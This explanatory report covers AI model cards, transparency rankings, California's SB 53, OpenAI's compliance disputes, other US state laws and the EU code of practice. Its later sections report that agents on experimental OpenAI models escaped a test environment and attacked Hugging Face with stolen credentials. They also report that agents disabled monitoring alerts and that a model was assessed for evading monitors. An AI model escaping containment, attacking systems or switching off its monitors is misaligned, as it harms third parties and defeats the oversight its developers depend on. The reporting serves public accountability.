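The table gives the share of indicators satisfied in ten of the index's topics, for all 13 companies and for five of them.

| Topic | Average | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
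|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for people building on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Release process | 69% | 100% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 32% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Sources of training data | 31% | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% |
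| Impact | 29% | 86% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Computing power | 26% | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Usage data | 25% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Size and make-up of training data | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models. The average score for capabilities is only 40%, because the topic also includes harder disclosures. Just two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released what outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

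Risk evaluations were much less common, with only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publishing them at release. Google did not get credit, possibly because its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks after the model. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked.

Wan and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of what developers disclose and omit. Good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in court. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and many see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. The companies gave similar reasons. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for training compute, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods.

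IBM nonetheless earned all 34 points for what goes into a model. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data. IBM's score shows that a company can answer every question in the part of the index where companies disclose least, but not that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM sells a fairly small model to businesses that want to know where the data came from, so disclosure helps its sales. It also wrote almost all its answers in the format of the index's own examples, so some of its lead may come from knowing how to present them.

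### The companies in the middle

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer followed with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Five of the most important developers scored in between: Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

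Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Their explanation is plausible and fits how Google and OpenAI defended missing cards without offering to publish more. But they are guessing at motives from five scores, and DeepSeek, which isn't a Forum member, scored 32.

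Developers with similar totals can also disclose different things. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85% of the indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four developers on fewer than 70%.

### Cards on Hugging Face

The index covers a few large companies. Far more developers share their models on Hugging Face, where the card is the main documentation. *What's documented in AI?* used data from October 2022, when fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models on the platform had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software searched each card for keywords to find which sections the developer had filled in.

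| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they made a model and left out how well it worked. Completion rates for the evaluation and limitations sections also fell over time. Cards that included results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had designed the format to replace. Automated tools for building models wrote about 85% of the environmental sections, so even the 2% figure is a poor measure of how many developers chose to report emissions.

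The researchers also tested whether a better card attracts more users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The team compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards it did not change.

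The result differed between two batches of models. For 16 models that received cards in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. For 26 models that received cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. Because the larger batch showed no benefit, the experiment is weak evidence that developers gain users by writing a good card.

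### The later repository studies

By 2025 cards had become more common and, on average, longer. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of about 1.9 million models. The average card had about 436 words, up from 191 in the 2022 data, but a small number of very long cards raised that average, and the median was roughly 238. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), summarizing this study in *AdaQE-CG*, say that documentation quality was declining as templates and automatic tools produced more of the text.

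Zhang and colleagues analysed 123,013 model cards and found almost nothing in them on safety, ethics or performance metrics, even though all the models had an associated scientific paper and might be expected to be better documented than most. Text-generation models, by far the largest group, tended to have less complete cards than other kinds.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tried to turn the information on 97,940 models into machine-readable inventories of their components. The tool they used filled in every basic field an inventory requires, but often left the fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact empty. Some of the missing information may have been in the cards in a form the tool didn't recognise, which would still be a problem for anyone who wants to check cards automatically.

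In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the cards had safety-specific fields. But many of the safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe the tests or the failures they had found.

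Studies differ on how strongly a model's popularity is related to the quality of its card. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a card's completeness and its model's likes (0.41) and a weaker one with downloads (0.29). *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier research in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Among the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card used. These results can all be true because little-used models often have poor cards, but among widely used models the developer's habits matter more than popularity. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety and governance terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

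*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined fewer cards more closely, comparing ten with 43 ethical requirements drawn from published guidelines and documentation templates. Five cards were from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for trending models. All ten described the quality of the training, the data or the results. Four of the praised cards and two of those for trending models assessed the risks of using the model. The researchers found few explanations of the factors that make accuracy vary, although the 2019 template has a section for them.

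### How the checklist affects the ranking

A company's ranking depends heavily on what researchers choose to count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, in the same month that it scored 14 out of 100 on the Stanford index.

The checklists weight items differently. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while energy use counts for 1% and usage statistics for nothing. The Stanford index gives a figure for water use the same weight as a risk evaluation. The studies also looked at different documents. The index scored Grok 3, while the Atlas team's review of leading developers covered Grok 4.1. The Atlas calls for some caution because the paper gives the number of items as 23 but lists 36 in its table.

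The Atlas found large gaps even with a checklist weighted towards safety. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, and the models lost 148 of them. They also lost 124 of 200 points for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act, and the average was 64%. OpenAI's two open-weight models each scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, whereas the Stanford index gave OpenAI 35 out of 100 for o3. As with IBM, the best score went to a developer that had prepared for the questions. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored 38 out of 42.

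Developers name the sections of their cards inconsistently, which makes disclosures even harder to count. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Usage information appeared under 97 of them.

### Comparing the frontier cards

Frontier developers more often give readers too much material than too little. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and related material, totaling about 476,000 words, for their article *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in Free Systems. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, which is about two hours' reading and well over 100 times the length of the median card on Hugging Face.

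Campsie and colleagues wanted to summarize each release on something the size of a Pokémon card, and found that some documents consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others concentrate on safety tests or the decision to release. Developers often used their own tests, sometimes because the public ones had become too easy. Even when two developers reported the same benchmark, they might have used different tools, different subsets of the questions or different amounts of reasoning. Both would get the point for publishing capability evaluations, but a buyer might still be unable to tell which model was better.

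The article also describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published earlier cards, which were enough for the high Atlas score.

### What the counts leave out

A point in any of these studies means that someone found a statement on the subject, not that the statement is accurate or useful. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the index's point for risk evaluations with o3 and Claude 4, yet the STREAM review found that neither company reported what results would have changed its conclusion about biological risk.

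An omission can also mislead, because the missing information may exist elsewhere. Chae and colleagues looked for usage policies in the cards and licences of the top 500 models and found them for only 21.2%. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in either place. Qwen models made up another 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the figure. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who reads only the card.

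The 2019 template allows for only some of these gaps. Mitchell and colleagues asked about training data but let developers with confidential data disclose very little, as most large companies now do. The template didn't ask for computing power, energy use, usage statistics or economic impact, so a company could follow it and still lose most of the points for those topics. It did ask for basic details such as the type of model, but six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in 2025 for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

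Cards depart most from the template in reporting results for different groups of people. Such results are rare in the Hugging Face cards and take up a few pages out of 200 in Anthropic's recent system cards. None of the Stanford index's 100 indicators specifically covers results by group, so a company could in principle score 100 without reporting whether its model works as well for women as for men.

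## How California and other US states wrote the card into law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law written for model cards and system cards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that not every developer was reporting consistently or in enough detail, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act's requirements are looser than that. It specifies when a developer must publish a report and makes some false statements in it illegal, but it leaves most of the content to the developer.

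### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and said that smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

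He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, prioritized "public-facing transparency requirements", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), and SB 53 followed that advice. The law doesn't require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer may release a model it considers dangerous if its own safety framework allows it, but must publish the framework and a summary of its findings.

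### The duties in section 22757.12

The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties are in one section of the state's Business and Professions Code. The table follows the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as it stood when the law took effect.

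| Clause | Who it applies to | Duty | Can the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Yes |
| (b) | Large frontier developers | Review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days | Yes |
| (c)(1) | All frontier developers | Publish seven basic items about each new model | Yes |
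| (c)(2) | Large frontier developers | Add four summaries about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| (d) | Large frontier developers | Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | No |
| (e) | All, with an extra rule for large ones | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | – |
| (f) | All frontier developers | Explain any redactions | Only the explanation |

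The seven basic items are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of this would fit on a product page. The items overlap with only the first two of the nine sections in the 2019 template, Model Details and Intended Use.

The four summaries cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. The act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without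 meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore leave out bias, child safety, mental health and hallucinations.

Under clause (c)(3), a developer complies if it puts the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The legislature did not define either kind of card. It accepted a document that companies were already publishing as a place to disclose a short list of facts. The next clause encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require it.

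The act is stricter on timing than any of the earlier pledges. A report is due by the time a model is deployed, and "deploy" means making the model available to third parties for use, whatever the company calls the release. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out under this law and was above the compute threshold, Google could hardly have defended a 22-day delay by calling the release experimental. The act makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which plainly covers outside red-teamers, but a company might try to stretch it to cover a public preview.

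The act also requires a report on a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but large developers decide what counts as substantial and explain their criteria in their own frameworks. An argument like the one over Google's Deep Think update would therefore depend on Google's criteria.

Under clause (d), large developers assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the act does not require the report to cover the internal-use summaries. Developers can still tell the public more, as OpenAI did in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which has a short section on the model's internal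 deployment.

Clause (e)'s ban on false statements probably changes a card's legal status more than the list of contents does. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card was only as reliable as the people who wrote it. Under SB 53, a large developer that misleads readers about catastrophic risk, or about whether it followed its framework, can face a civil penalty. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and does not cover claims about a model's coding ability or its treatment of different groups.

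Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These redaction rules apply only to information in documents that the law requires. The law doesn't require developers to disclose training data, test questions or elicitation methods, so leaving them out doesn't count as redaction and needs no explanation.

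### The shortest report that would comply

A large frontier developer could probably meet the requirements of clause (c) with something like this invented example:

> Example AI (example.com; contact us through the form on our site) released Model One on 1 March 2027. It supports English and produces text. It is intended for general assistance, and all users must follow our usage policy. Under our frontier AI framework, we assessed the model's potential to contribute to weapons attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, using automated tests and staff review. We found no catastrophic risk above the thresholds in the framework. No third-party evaluators took part. Our safety committee approved the release, as the framework requires.

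That text is 90 words long. It doesn't name a test, give a score or human baseline, or specify what result would have changed the conclusion, so it would score close to zero on the STREAM checklist. The act does not define "summary", so the Attorney General could argue that the second paragraph is too short to count as one. The statements would also have to be true, and Example AI would need a published framework that includes thresholds.

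A frontier developer with revenues of $500 million or less has to meet only the requirements in the first paragraph. It would face no civil penalty under the act even if it published nothing, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty for those companies is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 210 pages long, so SB 53 can't be the main reason that current cards are long. The law has more effect on developers that would otherwise publish late or not at all.

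### The 10^26 threshold

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its learned numbers) for each token of text. By that estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A compute threshold lets a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. A law that applied only to models above some level of ability would be much harder to write, because nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists, and measured ability depends on the test.

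A threshold based on computing power becomes weaker as developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). He was discussing how companies might pace AI development, not whether SB 53 applied to them. But most of those models may fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, particularly if his figure covers all of their training.

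SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, reported that someone had clarified on X that Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but clause (c) requires a report only when a company deploys a frontier model. SB 53 does not require a card for a model below the threshold, although the developer may have duties under the EU's rules, which start at 10^25.

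Anthropic could therefore publish such a card late, shorten it or drop it without breaking clause (c). The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models. General consumer protection law would still apply, and so would the separate ban on misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

It isn't clear which cards SB 53 requires. Another commenter on backslashN's post guessed from prices and likely hardware that the Fable and Mythos models were above 10^26 and that several Opus models were below it. SB 53 does not require a developer to state how much computing power it used or whether it regards a model as covered, so a reader of the Fable 5.1 card can't tell from the law whether Anthropic had to publish it.

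The act's method of counting operations also creates odd results. Operations used to modify a model are added to the original model's total, so a company could release a model just below the threshold and cross it with a later update that makes little difference to users. But the act does not mention the computing power used to train a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, so the smaller model could be highly capable and still fall below the threshold.

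California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. A lower threshold would meet resistance. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objecting that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That threshold would probably also cover many of Anthropic's own models that SB 53 misses.

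### Why companies wrote separate frameworks for the law

A large developer chooses what goes into its safety framework, but SB 53 then requires it to do what it has written. Failing to comply with the framework carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish one. This gives the card legal weight beyond its short list of required contents. If a company promises in its framework to apply a test or safeguard to every new model, it reports in the card whether it did so. The card can be evidence of a violation if the company openly reports a lapse, or if the relevant passage is vague or missing.

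The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. Before SB 53, a developer that broke an ambitious commitment faced criticism. Now it may also face a lawsuit from the Attorney General. A company with a modest framework has few commitments it could break. Developers can change a framework at any time, but they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days after a material change.

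Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could exceed or differ from the legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws, including California's and the EU's. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, which it says may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

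These reasons are sensible, since a policy written for researchers needs to change as the science does and may contain targets that a company's lawyers would not want a court to enforce. But if only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, a company can break a promise in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty for it.

A court might not accept that split. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices. The Attorney General could therefore argue that both are binding.

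### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged violation

The Midas Project made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

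OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company stood by its explanation in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI said that tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

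OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so the tests were proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company that finds its own rules unclear should fix them before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous.

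The Midas Project's second argument matters more for SB 53. The law lets OpenAI change its framework and publish the reasons within 30 days, so the company could easily have amended the framework to match the reading it preferred. If it can instead reinterpret the framework in the card for the model in question, the duty to follow the framework becomes much weaker. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

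The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so the dispute did not settle whether a developer can clarify its framework in this way.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the new allegations concerned the framework OpenAI wrote specifically for the law. The framework divides severe risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had since published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None assigned its model to a risk tier in any category.

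OpenAI repeated that it was confident it had complied, and said it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The framework has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers hard to measure before release. But OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its assessments under the framework,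 along with the results. Any tiers OpenAI assigned would seem to be among those results.

For cyber offence, the omission may not matter much. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, a level that Forlini describes as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Tier 3 in the newer framework covers much the same ability, so a reader can infer the tier from the rating.

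Loss of control is a harder case because the Preparedness Framework has no matching assessment, as the Midas Project pointed out. In the newer framework, a model reaches Tier 2 if it performs at roughly the level of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including checks on its written reasoning. OpenAI's card discusses Astra's ability to evade monitors at length. It therefore includes much of the evidence a reader would want, but it doesn't give the company's conclusion about whether Astra had reached Tier 2.

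Both sets of allegations depend partly on how much computing power the models used, which outsiders can't easily check. If any of them used fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI may not have owed a transparency report for it. In February, at least, the company based its defence on the wording of its policy, not on computing power.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, and announced on 21 July that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

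SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The act's definitions help explain why. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and these models were still in testing. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

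The fourth kind is closer to what happened. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company may not meet all of these conditions.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that damaged only its developer's own systems. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout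 a model's development.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of the complaint cites two older laws rather than SB 53. They are section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance.

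Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after repeatedly assuring the public that its testing was secure. The complaint states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted summaries. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

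OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the attack by publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The introduction to the complaint relies on OpenAI's general assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and does not mention SB 53 or quote a system card. SB 53 could come into the case, because a violation of another law can support a claim under section 17200, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But Bonta's main claims don't depend on SB 53, and they avoid two of its limits. SB 53's reporting duties start largely at deployment, while a nuisance claim can cover what a company does during testing. SB 53 also caps each penalty at $1 million, while the older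 laws let a court order a company to change how it works.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October announcement that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer, but Bonta complained of evasive answers to his subpoenas, which suggests that silence carries risks too.

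### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The original version was stricter than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered some models distilled from larger ones. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

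| | California | New York, as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

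Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53. Illinois and New York have thus mostly followed California's approach of letting developers write their own frameworks and then holding them to what they wrote. New York's main additions, faster incident reports and a dedicated office, don't determine how much a company has to put in a card.

Congress could override all three states' laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a legislative proposal to preempt them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California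 was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

By then Congress had at least two proposals for a federal safety law: the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and could forestall stronger rules later. Sacks had attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. The two criticisms are compatible, because a bill can apply to many developers and require little of each.

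SB 53 lets California designate a federal standard for reporting safety incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal standard instead. The act has no similar provision for transparency reports, so a card would remain a state requirement unless Congress preempted it or a court struck it down.

### How much should the law prescribe?

Supporters of SB 53 see its flexibility as a strength. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify* favours letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims.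 The evidence then informs later laws.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was on the report's advisory group, had argued for transparency before SB 53 existed, in a 2024 article for Time. He wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was much more worried about AI than Ball was. They agreed that companies should disclose new capabilities, the goals they train models to follow and their arguments that a model is safe. They also agreed that whistleblowers needed protection. Disclosure is appealing partly because people can support it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

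Several of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* have a stake in the question, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group whose advice SB 53 followed and now works at Anthropic. Another writer has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, and Ball now works at OpenAI.

Models quickly outgrew the common biology benchmarks, which gives the argument some support. If California had written those benchmarks into law in 2025, developers would now be spending effort on tests that can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

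The case against SB 53 is that it relies on companies' own accounts much more than it verifies them. No official has to read a card before a model is released, and a company can lawfully report that it used no third-party evaluators. The state learns about internal risks from summaries that the companies write. A company can also write an unclear rule and then offer its own interpretation after critics object, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed. Ziosi and her colleagues accept part of this criticism and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

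Flexibility about tests also doesn't explain why the law requires so little information about the tests developers choose. California could have left that choice to the companies and still required them to report the basic facts on the STREAM checklist, such as the number of questions and the scores of human experts. Those facts are useful whatever the test is, and a requirement to report them would not go out of date when a benchmark did. The redaction rule would have protected details that were dangerous to publish.

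## What the EU code of practice asks for and who gets to read it

The EU's code of practice asks developers for many of the testing details that California left out of SB 53. Developers send most of these details to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. The public gets a summary only under certain conditions.

### The code's legal standing

The code is a voluntary way to comply with binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Article 53 of the act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists four duties: keep technical documentation, give usage information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, assess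 and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 operations of training, a tenth of California's.

The European Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the act, so signing may not protect a company whose documents are poor. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET wrote signatories gain, which would mean that regulators assume they comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* offers signatories only "increased trust". Companies that don't sign are still bound by the act and must show compliance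 by other means.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to meet the transparency and copyright rules another way. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include Alibaba or DeepSeek.

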